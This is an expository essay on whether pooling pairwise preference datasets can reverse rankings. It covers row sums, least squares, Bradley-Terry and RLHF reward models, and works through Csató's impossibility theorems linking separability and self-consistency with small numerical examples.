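# Does the ranking of two responses survive when pairwise preference datasets are pooled?

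## How do pairwise preferences become a ranking, and what does pooling do to them?

Pairwise preference data are answers to the question "Which of these two is better?" Examples include chess results, taste tests, and the judgments that AI companies buy in bulk, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Writers on sport call the things being ranked *players*. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions, call them *alternatives* or *objects*. For language models they are *responses*, and we will use that word for all of them.

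Pairwise comparisons are appealing because people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a response a well-calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The preferences then have to be converted into one score per response, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

*Pooling* two datasets means adding their comparison counts together and fitting one ranking to the total. A *reversal* occurs when response A ranks above response B in each dataset but below it in the pooled data. Whether this can happen depends on the method that turns comparisons into scores and on which pairs the annotators compared.

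### Counts, margins and a graph

For example, suppose dataset 1 contains three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. Annotators compared A with B ten times and preferred A six times. They compared B with C fifty times and preferred B 45 times. Nobody compared A with C.

Two matrices hold all of it. The *matches matrix* $M$ has as its entry $m_{ij}$ the number of times annotators compared responses $i$ and $j$. The *results matrix* $A$ has as its entry $a_{ij}$ the wins of $i$ over $j$ minus the losses. (The clash with response A is unfortunate but standard; the matrix appears only in formulas.) With rows and columns in the order A, B, C:

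$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&10&0\\10&0&50\\0&50&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\-2&0&40\\0&-40&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Csató (2017) uses this pair of matrices in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*. Separating them is useful because whoever designs the data collection determines $M$, possibly before anyone has expressed an opinion, while $A$ contains all the opinions. The pattern in $M$ is the *comparison structure*, and it does not depend on the outcomes.

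One can also draw $M$ as a network, the *comparison graph*, whose nodes are the responses and whose edges carry the comparison counts as weights. For dataset 1 the graph is a chain from A to B to C, with a thin first link and a thick second one. The same information has a third form, the *Laplacian* $L$, which has each response's total number of comparisons $d_i=\sum_j m_{ij}$ on the diagonal and the negated pair counts everywhere else:

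$$L_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&-10&0\\-10&60&-50\\0&-50&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ranking the responses requires solving a linear system whose matrix is the Laplacian.

### Row sums, and why they mislead

The simplest score is the *row sum* $s_i=\sum_j a_{ij}$, a response's total wins minus its total losses. In dataset 1 the row sums are 2 for A, 38 for B and −40 for C. B ranks first by a wide margin, even though annotators who compared A and B directly mostly preferred A.

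B ranks above A because it collected 40 net wins against C, a weak opponent that A was never compared with. If B's success rate against C stays at 0.8 net wins per comparison, the ranking depends on how many times B and C are compared. After four comparisons, B's row sum would be 1.2 and A would still lead with 2. After six, B's would be 2.8 and B would lead, even though neither B nor anyone's opinion of B had changed. Dividing each row sum by the number of comparisons doesn't fix this. B then scores 38/60, about 0.63, against 2/10 for A, because five sixths of B's comparisons were against C.

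Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, notes that row sums suit a *balanced design*, in which every pair is compared the same number of times, as in a round-robin tournament. In other designs the schedule affects the row sums, since an easy set of opponents can yield more wins than a hard one. Csató also repeats a warning from David (1987) that no entirely satisfactory ranking exists when the numbers of comparisons differ appreciably.

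### Least squares

A better method asks for scores whose *differences* match the results. If annotators compared $i$ and $j$ at all, their average margin is $a_{ij}/m_{ij}$, which runs from −1 (all losses) to 1 (all wins). The *least squares ranking* picks scores $q$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\left(\frac{a_{ij}}{m_{ij}}-(q_i-q_j)\right)^2,$$

where the sum covers the pairs with $m_{ij}>0$. A pair with fifty comparisons therefore weighs five times as much as a pair with ten. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives one equation per response:

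$$\sum_j m_{ij}(q_i-q_j)=s_i,\qquad\text{or, for all responses together,}\qquad Lq=s.$$

For each response, the total net wins that the scores predict against its actual opponents must equal the net wins it actually got. The outcomes affect the scores only through these actual totals, which are the row sums. Least squares adds the Laplacian, which corrects each row sum for the strength of the response's opponents. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so we also require the scores to sum to zero.

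In dataset 1, response A is compared only with B, so $10(q_A-q_B)=2$ and A scores 0.2 above B. Response C is also compared only with B, so $50(q_C-q_B)=-40$ and C scores 0.8 below B. The scores for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, so A ranks first again, as it does in the direct comparisons.

Csató traces the method to Thurstone (1927) and Horst (1932). *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) calls it HodgeRank and presents it as a generalisation of the Borda count (in this setting, a response's average success against the other responses) to data with missing comparisons and unequal counts. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes it among its methods for ranking language models.

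### Bradley-Terry

Least squares treats a margin as a plain quantity. The *Bradley-Terry model* treats it as the outcome of chance. Each response $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(u_i-u_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 1 higher than another has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the model to Zermelo in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

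To fit it, statisticians use maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the scores that make the observed results as probable as possible. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The quantity to maximise is $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives, for each response,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j m_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i-u_j).$$

Observed wins equal expected wins. This is very close to the least squares condition, and a little algebra brings the two closer still. Count wins minus losses on both sides and the Bradley-Terry equation becomes

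$$s_i=\sum_j m_{ij}\tanh\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{2}\right).$$

Least squares and Bradley-Terry use the same row sums and comparison counts, but differ in the curve that links a score gap to an expected margin. The curve is a straight line for least squares, while for Bradley-Terry it is nearly straight around zero and then flattens, because no response can win more than all of its comparisons. When the margin is near zero, the Bradley-Terry gap is about twice the least squares gap, and for lopsided results it is much more than twice.

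The Bradley-Terry equations generally have no closed-form solution and must be solved iteratively, but Dataset 1 is an exception. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that when a response has exactly one neighbour in the comparison graph, and each of the two has beaten the other at least once, the fitted gap between them reproduces their win rate exactly. B is the only neighbour of both A and C, so the gap between A and B is $\ln(6/4)\approx0.405$ and the gap between B and C is $\ln(45/5)\approx2.197$. The order is again A, B, C.

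In a balanced design, the three methods would have produced the same ranking. With $n$ responses and $m$ comparisons for every pair, $Lq = mnq$, so the least squares scores are the row sums divided by $mn$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores when both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution and each response can take any score. The comparison structure makes the methods disagree only when it is uneven, as it nearly always is in practice.

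### When the scores exist and are unique

Row sums can be computed for any data. The other two methods work only if the set of compared pairs meets certain conditions, and for Bradley-Terry the outcomes must meet conditions too.

Least squares has a unique solution only if the comparison graph is *connected*, meaning that a path of comparisons links every response to every other. If the graph splits into two unconnected parts, every score in one part can be raised by the same amount without changing the fit, so the data contain no information about how the two parts compare. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) also proves the converse, that a connected graph guarantees a unique solution.

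Bradley-Terry also needs a connected graph, for the same reason. It has a further condition, which Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, take from Ford (1957). Every response must be linked to every other by a chain of wins, in which the first response has beaten the second, the second has beaten the third, and so on. Suppose B had won all fifty of its comparisons with C. No chain of wins would then lead from C to any other response. Widening the gap between B and C would always raise the likelihood, so the fitted gap would grow without limit, whereas least squares would put it at 1.0 on the same data. Dataset 1 meets the condition because C beat B five times and A and B each beat the other.

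Csató (2014) compares the same requirements in *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking* and notes that the one for least squares is weaker. People who fit Bradley-Terry to sparse data usually avoid the problem. Newman adds a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing the results, that treats every probability of beating an average response as equally likely. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list ridge penalties, which shrink scores toward zero, as another way to guarantee a single finite answer.

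### From rankings to reward models

Bradley-Terry matters for AI because of *reward models*. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry-style scalar models as still the standard reward interface in RLHF.

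The training data are triples: a prompt, the response that the annotator preferred ($y^+$) and the one that the annotator passed over ($y^-$). Halpern and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\right).$$

This is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, with $r_\theta(x,y)$ in place of the free score $u_i$. For one prompt, if the network is flexible enough to give each response any score, minimising the loss is the same as fitting A, B and C above. Here too, only differences between scores are meaningful, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a reward on its own has no probabilistic interpretation.

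When a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the mistake carries over to the language model trained with it. Halpern and colleagues point out that when developers optimise hard against the reward, even a small difference in reward between two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other.

The data for such a model seldom come from one source. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA used the Bradley-Terry objective to train a reward model on 82,000 pairs. The model is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on top. About 10,000 of the pairs came from a public dataset called HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. NVIDIA made the rest in-house by pairing a deliberately off-topic response from a stronger model with a proper response from a weaker one. The comparisons in this third source hardly resemble those an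 annotator would meet in ordinary chat. Other mixtures are larger and more varied. The training set behind *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) merges eight datasets, nearly 800,000 pairs in all, with preferences from paid annotators, Reddit users and the language model GPT-4. *RightDiff* (2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from four public sources to train a reward model that writes out its judgments.

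One reason to pool preferences is coverage, because no single pool of annotators is good at everything. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 annotators from two vendors, Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts and Translated for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training caused the difference, though they allow that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Pools also differ in size. *MixDPO* (2026) reports about 115 annotators for Anthropic's HH dataset and 3,196 for Community Alignment.

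The other motive is that the language model changes during training. A reward model trained only on comparisons of an early version's responses may score a later version's responses badly, so *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recommended collecting new comparisons during training. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches. As the chat model improved, annotators found its responses harder to tell apart, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with several models supplying responses for annotation after each round. In every round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data then available. Successive campaigns therefore differ in who judges the responses and in which responses are compared with each other.

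### Adding two datasets that agree

Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant. Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model, whose ranking then helped an algorithm set priorities. Researchers usually pool answers because each person answers too few questions to fit an accurate individual model. But Bradley-Terry was originally meant to describe one decision-maker whose choices are noisy, and Noothigattu and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to suppose that it also describes a crowd. Standard reward modelling relies on the same assumption and, as Halpern and colleagues put it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

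In matrix terms pooling could hardly be simpler. The pooled matches matrix is $M_1+M_2$ and the pooled results matrix is $A_1+A_2$. Row sums and Laplacians add as well, so the pooled least squares scores solve

$$(L_1+L_2)\,q=s_1+s_2.$$

Pooling datasets adds their log-likelihoods in a Bradley-Terry model and their losses in a reward model. It can also make a dataset usable when it has too few comparisons on its own. Adding comparisons never removes an edge from the graph or breaks a chain of wins, so if either dataset meets the conditions for a unique fit over all the responses, the pool does too.

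Dataset 2 comes from a different group of annotators. They also compared A with B ten times and preferred A in six. Their other fifty comparisons were between A and C, not B and C, and A won 32 to 18. The graph is again a chain, this time with A in the middle, so the separate fits again follow directly from the win rates.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| B against C | 45–5 | no comparisons |
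| A against C | no comparisons | 32–18 |
| Row sums of A, B, C | 2, 38, −40 | 16, −2, −14 |
| Least squares gaps | A−B = 0.2, B−C = 0.8 | A−B = 0.2, A−C = 0.28 |
| Bradley-Terry gaps | A−B = 0.405, B−C = 2.197 | A−B = 0.405, A−C = 0.575 |

Both datasets rank A above B above C under both least squares and Bradley-Terry. Their comparisons of A and B have identical results, but they differ on how much worse C is. The least squares scores put C 1.0 below A in dataset 1, inferred through B, but only 0.28 below A in dataset 2. Perhaps the second group of annotators didn't mind whatever the first group disliked about C. The conflict isn't visible in either dataset alone, because neither contains comparisons for all three pairs.

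The pooled data include direct comparisons of all three pairs. A leads B by 12 to 8, B leads C by 45 to 5, and A leads C by 32 to 18. One set of three scores now has to account for all 120 comparisons, which leaves open whether A still ranks above B.

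## Can any sensible ranking method rule out reversals?

Under least squares, A leads B by 0.2 in each dataset, but pooling the two datasets puts B above A. The pool contains 20 comparisons of A with B, 50 of A with C, and 50 of B with C. The row sums of A and B are 18 and 36. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives $90(q_A-q_B)=-18$, so B leads by 0.2.

Unlike least squares, ranking by row sums never reverses an order that both datasets agree on. Row sums add, so a response with the higher row sum in both datasets also has the higher row sum in the pool. (In the example, the row sums from the two datasets don't agree on how to rank A and B, so there is no shared order to reverse.) But row sums ignore the strength of a response's opponents. Several theorems show that, on uneven data, no method can both rule out reversals and adjust for opponents' strength.

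### Five versions of the rule

*Separability* is the rule that pooling must not cause reversals. If a method ranks A at least as high as B in each of two datasets over the same responses, it must rank A at least as high as B in the pool, and strictly higher if A was strictly ahead in at least one of them. The rule applies whatever the datasets' comparison structures. Other writers call it consistency, reinforcement or strong order preservation.

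*Order preservation* is a weaker form of separability that applies only when every response has the same number of comparisons within each dataset. An example is a league that adds up the results from two halves of a season in which every team plays every week, though the pairings may differ between the halves. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, define it a little more broadly, but the narrow version is enough for what follows.

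*Result consistency*, which Csató proposed, applies only to datasets with the same comparison structure, so only the outcomes can differ. For example, two groups of annotators might judge the same list of pairs. *Equality preservation* requires only that if A and B tie in each dataset, they also tie in the pool. *Flatness preservation* is weaker still, since it applies only when all the responses tie in each dataset.

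Separability implies the other four. Equality preservation also implies flatness preservation, because if every pair stays tied, so does the whole set. The requirements don't form a single chain of implications. Least squares is result consistent, as the next section proves, but it fails both order preservation and equality preservation. It preserves flatness because its scores are all zero exactly when the row sums are all zero, and row sums of zero remain zero when datasets are pooled.

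| Requirement | Row sums | Least squares | Fair bets (an eigenvector method, described below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | yes | no | no |
| Order preservation | yes | no | no |
| Result consistency | yes | yes | no |
| Equality preservation | yes | no | no |
| Flatness preservation | yes | yes | yes |

### Separability in voting theory

Separability comes from the study of elections, where pooling means counting the ballots of two districts together. A *point system*, or scoring rule, gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and ranks the candidates by their totals. The best-known example, the Borda count, gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on the ballot. In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, Smith (1973) found necessary and sufficient conditions for a voting procedure to be a point system.

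Point systems are separable because points add. Conversely, Smith proved that any separable procedure that is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, is a generalised point system, which may use further sets of points to break ties. To guarantee an ordinary point system, a large enough majority must also always prevail, meaning that if one district ranks A above B, enough copies of that district outweigh any other district.

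Young proved related theorems for procedures that pick winners rather than full rankings. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, survey more than forty such results. They list Young's 1974 theorem as singling out the Borda count and his 1975 theorem as singling out scoring rules in general. Both assume a version of separability for winners: if two districts share any winners, exactly those shared winners win the combined election. Myerson, in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, later showed that the result also holds for ballots that aren't rankings.

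A weaker guarantee avoids these theorems. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, applied the rule to whole rankings instead of single pairs and found that Kemeny's method, which is not a scoring rule, then satisfies it. Kemeny's method gives every possible ranking a total, the number of pairwise votes that agree with it minus the number that disagree, and picks the ranking with the highest total. Pooling datasets adds these totals, whatever the comparison structures, so a ranking with the highest total in both datasets also has the highest total in the pool.

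That would have kept A above B in the example, where A, B, C is a best ranking in both datasets. But it requires the two datasets to agree on the complete order. Suppose that in one dataset A beats C by 5 net votes, C beats B by 5, and B beats A by 3. Kemeny's ranking is A, C, B. In the other, C beats A by 5, A beats B by 1, and B and C are level, so Kemeny's ranking is C, A, B. Both rankings have A above B. In the pool, C beats B by 5, B beats A by 2, and A and C are level, so Kemeny's ranking is C, B, A. The disagreement over where to rank C was enough to reverse A and B.

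The voting theorists had little reason to worry about the drawbacks of separability. A voter who ranks all the candidates has in effect compared every pair once, so an election is always a balanced design, with no differences in opposition for a method to adjust for. Csató notes that Young used the rule only in this setting.

### What separability costs

Separability has a drawback when the data are uneven. Csató proves that, together with two very mild conditions, it implies *independence of irrelevant matches*, which means that the order of two responses $i$ and $j$ can't depend on comparisons between two other responses, $k$ and $\ell$.

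The two mild conditions are hard to object to. *Neutrality* here means that swapping the labels of two responses swaps their places in the ranking. *Symmetry* means that if the two responses in every pair beat each other equally often, all responses tie, however many comparisons each has.

The proof works by building datasets whose results cancel.

1. Reversing every result must reverse the ranking. Suppose instead that a method ranks $i$ at least as high as $j$ in some dataset, and still ranks $i$ strictly above $j$ after every win has become a loss. Pool the original with its reversed copy. All results cancel, so by symmetry $i$ and $j$ tie. By separability $i$ is strictly ahead. Both can't be true.
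2. Now suppose that independence of irrelevant matches fails. Then there are two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in the comparisons between $k$ and $\ell$, and the method ranks $i$ at least as high as $j$ in $D$ but strictly below $j$ in $D'$.
3. Take four datasets: $D$ with all results reversed, $D'$ as it stands, $D$ with the labels $i$ and $j$ swapped, and $D'$ with both changes. By neutrality and step 1, $j$ ranks at least as high as $i$ in all four. In the two that come from $D'$, it ranks strictly higher.
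4. Pool all four. For every pair that includes $i$ or $j$, the results of $D$ and $D'$ are the same, so the reversed $D$ cancels $D'$, and the relabelled $D$ cancels the relabelled and reversed $D'$. For $k$ and $\ell$, relabelling $i$ and $j$ changes nothing, so each dataset cancels its own reversed version. All other pairs cancel as well.
5. Every result in the pool is therefore zero, and by symmetry $i$ and $j$ tie. By separability $j$ is strictly ahead. The assumption in step 2 must be false.

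The number of comparisons doesn't cancel in step 4, it only grows. But symmetry applies regardless of the counts, so this doesn't matter.

Independence of irrelevant matches is desirable in a round-robin, but it causes problems when responses face different opponents. Suppose $i$ has beaten $k$ and $j$ has beaten $\ell$. Whether $i$ or $j$ did better depends on whether $k$ or $\ell$ is harder to beat. The most obvious evidence about that comes from direct comparisons of $k$ with $\ell$, which a separable method has to ignore.

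Independence of irrelevant matches has odd consequences, even in a small example. Four responses stand in a ring, with one comparison between each pair of neighbours: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. The annotator prefers 4 to 3 and has no preference in the other three comparisons, which count as draws. Least squares gives response 1 a score of 0.125 and response 2 a score of −0.125, because 1 drew with 4, while 2 drew with the weaker response 3. If 3 had beaten 4 instead, the two scores would change places. Under independence of irrelevant matches, the order of 1 and 2 can't depend on the outcome between 3 and 4. Since the two cases are mirror images, a neutral method that meets this condition must rank 1 and 2 equally in both.

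González-Díaz and colleagues concluded that when players have different opponents, independence of irrelevant matches is "a property one would rather not have". Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, quotes this with approval and cites Swiss-system chess tournaments as an example, since players play the same number of games but face different opponents. Preference data can be far more lopsided. A win over one of NVIDIA's deliberately off-topic responses adds as much to a row sum as a win over an excellent one.

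One might hope for a compromise that adjusts for opponents a little and stays separable. The natural candidate is the *generalised row sum*, which Chebotarev introduced in 1989. It solves

$$(I+\varepsilon L)\,x=(1+\varepsilon mn)\,s,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $n$ the number of responses, $m$ the largest number of comparisons for any pair, and $\varepsilon$ a positive number that sets how much opponents count. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero the scores become row sums, and as it grows the ranking becomes that of least squares. Csató gives two four-response datasets in which responses 1 and 2 tie for every value of $\varepsilon$. In the pool, response 2 leads for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small. (Under least squares it leads by 1/17.) So even a slight adjustment for opponents breaks separability.

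### Self-consistency

It's one thing to say that opponents' strength ought to count and another to say exactly how. Chebotarev and Shamis made the idea precise in 1997 with a requirement called *self-consistency*. Csató explains it through a handful of cases. Response $i$ must rank above response $j$ if it has

- better results against the same opponents, or against equally strong ones;
- the same results against stronger opponents;
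- better results against stronger opponents.

If $i$ and $j$ have the same results against the same or equally strong opponents, they must tie. An opponent's strength is its place in the method's own ranking, so the ranking must agree with the judgments one would make if it were true, which is where the name comes from.

The requirement is not very strict. Applying it means pairing each comparison of $i$ with a comparison of $j$, so it doesn't directly constrain two responses with different numbers of comparisons, and it often allows several rankings. It also doesn't imply neutrality. Suppose four responses form a chain, with draws between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 is self-consistent, although every comparison was a draw. Response 1 ranks above response 4 because 1's only opponent, 2, ranks above 4's only opponent, 3.

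Least squares is self-consistent. It chooses scores so that, for every response, the differences between its actual results and the margins predicted by the scores sum to zero. Suppose $i$ has results at least as good as $j$'s, against opponents at least as strong, with a strict advantage somewhere, but scores no higher than $j$. Then the predicted margins for $i$ are no larger than the matching ones for $j$. Each of $i$'s differences is therefore at least as large as the matching one for $j$, and at least one is larger, so the two sums can't both be zero.

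The argument holds whenever the predicted margin rises with the score gap. Bradley-Terry's predicted win probability also rises with the gap, so Bradley-Terry is self-consistent whenever its scores exist. Chebotarev and Shamis prove more generally that a method is self-consistent exactly when its scores solve a system of equations with this kind of monotone form.

Row sums are not self-consistent, because they violate the condition for two responses that have the same results but where one had stronger opponents. Csató shows that they satisfy all the other conditions.

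The ring from before proves an impossibility theorem: no self-consistent ranking method can always keep the order of two responses independent of comparisons between other responses. Responses 1 and 3 both faced 2 and 4. Response 1 drew twice, while 3 drew with 2 and lost to 4, so self-consistency puts 1 above 3. It also puts 4 above 2, since both faced 1 and 3 and only 4 has a win. If 2 ranked at least as high as 1, then 4 would rank above 3, and 1 would have drawn with a stronger pair (2 and 4) than 2 did (1 and 3). Self-consistency would then put 1 above 2, which is a contradiction, so 1 must rank above 2. If the result between 3 and 4 were reversed, the same reasoning would put 2 above 1, even though neither took part in that comparison.

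Therefore, no method is both self-consistent and independent of irrelevant matches. Separability, neutrality and symmetry together imply independence of irrelevant matches, so no neutral and symmetric method can be both separable and self-consistent.

The conflict disappears in a round-robin, where row sums, generalised row sums and least squares all give the same ranking and meet both requirements. It also eases in some designs between the two extremes. Csató shows that if $i$ has been compared with each other response as many times as $j$ has, least squares ranks the two without regard to comparisons among the others, even if the rest of the design is uneven.

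### Equal numbers of comparisons don't help

The theorem above concerns full separability, which applies however much the two datasets differ. A reasonable weaker requirement is order preservation, which rules out reversals only when all responses have equally many comparisons. Csató (2018) proves in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* that even this requirement is incompatible with self-consistency. The proof doesn't need neutrality or symmetry, and it uses only four responses and eight comparisons.

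In the first dataset, the four responses again form a ring (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, 4 with 1), but all four comparisons are draws. In the second dataset, responses 1 and 2 each lose to 3 and draw with 4. Every response has two comparisons in each dataset, so order preservation applies.

**In the first dataset, all four responses must tie.** Responses 1 and 3 tie because they drew with the same opponents, 2 and 4. Responses 2 and 4 tie for the same reason. If 2 ranked above 1, then 2 and 4 would both rank above 1 and 3, so response 1 would have drawn with stronger opponents than response 2 did. Self-consistency would then put 1 above 2, a contradiction. The same argument with the roles swapped rules out 1 ranking above 2.

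In the second dataset, responses 1 and 2 tie because they had identical results against identical opponents. Response 3 ranks above response 4 because they faced the same two opponents, and 3 beat both while 4 drew with both.

Order preservation requires responses 1 and 2 to tie in the pool, because they tied in each dataset. It also requires response 3 to rank above response 4, because they tied in the first dataset and 3 was ahead in the second.

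**Self-consistency forbids the tie.** Here are the four comparisons of each response, lined up:

| Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|
| draw with 2 | draw with 1 |
| draw with 4 | draw with 3 |
| loss to 3 | loss to 3 |
| draw with 4 | draw with 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 have the same result in every line. If they tie, their opponents in the first line are equally strong. The last two lines are identical. In the second line, response 2 drew with 3, while response 1 drew with 4, which ranks below 3. Response 2 therefore has the same results against stronger opposition and must rank strictly higher than response 1. This contradicts the tie and completes the proof.

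Least squares necessarily gives the result that self-consistency requires. Its pooled scores for responses 1 to 4 are −5/24, −3/24, 9/24 and −1/24, so response 2 leads response 1 by 1/12.

This example breaks a tie rather than reversing a ranking, but a small change produces a reversal. If every comparison is repeated twenty times, each draw becomes a 10–10 split, each loss to response 3 becomes 0–20, and every response has exactly 40 comparisons in each dataset. Two results are then moved slightly in favour of response 1, so that it beats response 2 by 11–9 in the first dataset and response 4 by 11–9 in the second. Least squares now puts response 1 ahead of response 2 by 0.075 in the first dataset and by 0.05 in the second, but puts response 2 ahead by 0.025 in the pool.

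Csató reports that González-Díaz and colleagues compared a number of ranking methods and found that most of them violate order preservation. Before Csató's proof, it wasn't clear whether those methods shared an avoidable flaw. The proof shows that no method can satisfy order preservation without giving up self-consistency. Bradley-Terry was one of the best methods overall in the same comparison, so a method can violate order preservation and still be a good choice.

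I would put more weight on self-consistency than on order preservation, and so it seems does most of the literature on incomplete comparisons.

Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence of irrelevant matches. Without self-consistency, a response can do just as well against stronger opponents and get no credit for it. Scoring each dataset separately and then combining the scores does not help either, because Csató proves that no such method is self-consistent if it is neutral and ignores the order of the datasets.

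### Simpson's paradox

Csató, crediting an anonymous referee, describes these reversals as a version of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that appears in each of several groups of data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The connection is easiest to see with responses D and E that annotators compared only with a third response, F:

| | First group | Second group | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
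| D against F | 9–1 (90%) | 30–70 (30%) | 39–71 (35%) |
| E against F | 80–20 (80%) | 2–8 (20%) | 82–28 (75%) |

D has a better record than E in both groups but a much worse one in the pool. This happens because the second group thought far more highly of F than the first group did, and most of D's comparisons came from the second group while most of E's came from the first. Since D and E were each compared only with F, least squares and Bradley-Terry both rank them by their win rates, so both methods reverse the ranking when the groups are pooled.

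In this table the totals are uneven, with 10 comparisons for D and 100 for E in the first group and these numbers swapped in the second. Simpson's paradox usually takes this form. Evening out the group sizes, as is usually advised, isn't enough for rankings, as Csató's four responses show. Their totals are equal throughout, but in the pool response 1 was compared once with the strong response 3 and twice with the weaker response 4, while response 2 was compared twice with 3 and once with 4.

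The theorem shows that every self-consistent method has bad cases. Csató writes that the incompatibility doesn't mean a method will always work badly, only that any method can give problematic results at times. How often reversals occur in real preference data is an empirical question that this type of argument can't settle.

### Balanced and complete data

Pooling balanced datasets does not cause reversals under row sums, least squares or generalised row sums, because all three give the same ranking on balanced data and row sums are separable. Some other methods reverse orders even in a round-robin, so uneven comparison structures can't explain every reversal.

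*Fair bets* is one of them. It belongs to a family of methods that find their scores as the eigenvector of a matrix, and social choice theorists have studied it widely. Imagine that for every loss, the loser pays the winner an amount equal to the loser's own score. The fair bets scores are those at which everyone breaks even:

$$f_i\times(\text{losses of } i)=\sum_j (\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j)\times f_j,$$

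with a draw counting as half a win and half a loss. A win over a highly rated response is therefore worth more than a win over a poor one.

Csató gives two round-robins with the same four responses in which 1 and 4 tie under fair bets. In the first, response 2 beats 3 and all the other comparisons are draws. In the second, 1 beats 2, 4 beats 3, and the rest are draws. Responses 1 and 4 each score 1/4 in the first and 3/8 in the second, but when the two are pooled, response 1 scores 163/512 and response 4 scores 157/512. In the second round-robin alone, 2 and 3 are equally good, so beating either is worth the same. Pooling adds 2's win over 3, so 1's win over 2 counts for more than 4's win over 3.

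A variant that adds the fair bets score to a mirror-image score based on losses can reverse a ranking even when both datasets are round-robins. Csató gives an example in which it ranks response 3 above response 1 in each dataset, but 1 above 3 when the two are pooled. He considers this a strong argument against the whole family. This failure does seem worse than that of least squares, which can be explained by the responses having faced different opponents. That explanation isn't available here, because in a round-robin every response is compared with every other.

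The contrast is even sharper in decision analysis, where people often compare every pair and say *how many times* better one alternative is than the other. If $c_{ij}$ is the answer for $i$ over $j$, then $c_{ji}=1/c_{ij}$. To combine several people's answers, one takes their geometric mean for each pair. The *row geometric mean* method then scores alternative $i$ by the geometric mean of its row, $(c_{i1}c_{i2}\cdots c_{in})^{1/n}$.

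Csató (2017), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, proves that the row geometric mean is the only ranking method with three properties. First, the ranking doesn't depend on the labels of the alternatives. Second, if $i$ ranks at least as high as $j$ and their direct comparison then shifts in favour of $i$, then $i$ ranks strictly higher. Third, the method respects group consensus: if $i$ ranks at least as high as $j$ on each person's answers, it does so on the combined answers, and strictly higher if it was strictly ahead for anyone. This third property is separability for complete matrices.

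Other reasonable-looking methods violate the consensus property, even when every pair is compared. One such method adds the entries in each row instead of multiplying them. Suppose one person's rows for alternatives 1 and 2 are (1, 4, 4) and (1/4, 1, 9), with sums of 9 and 10.25, and a second person's are (1, 1/4, 4) and (4, 1, 1), with sums of 5.25 and 6. Alternative 2 is ahead of alternative 1 for both people. But the combined rows are (1, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 3), with sums of 6 and 5, so alternative 1 is ahead. The popular eigenvector method of Saaty (1980) also violates the consensus property.

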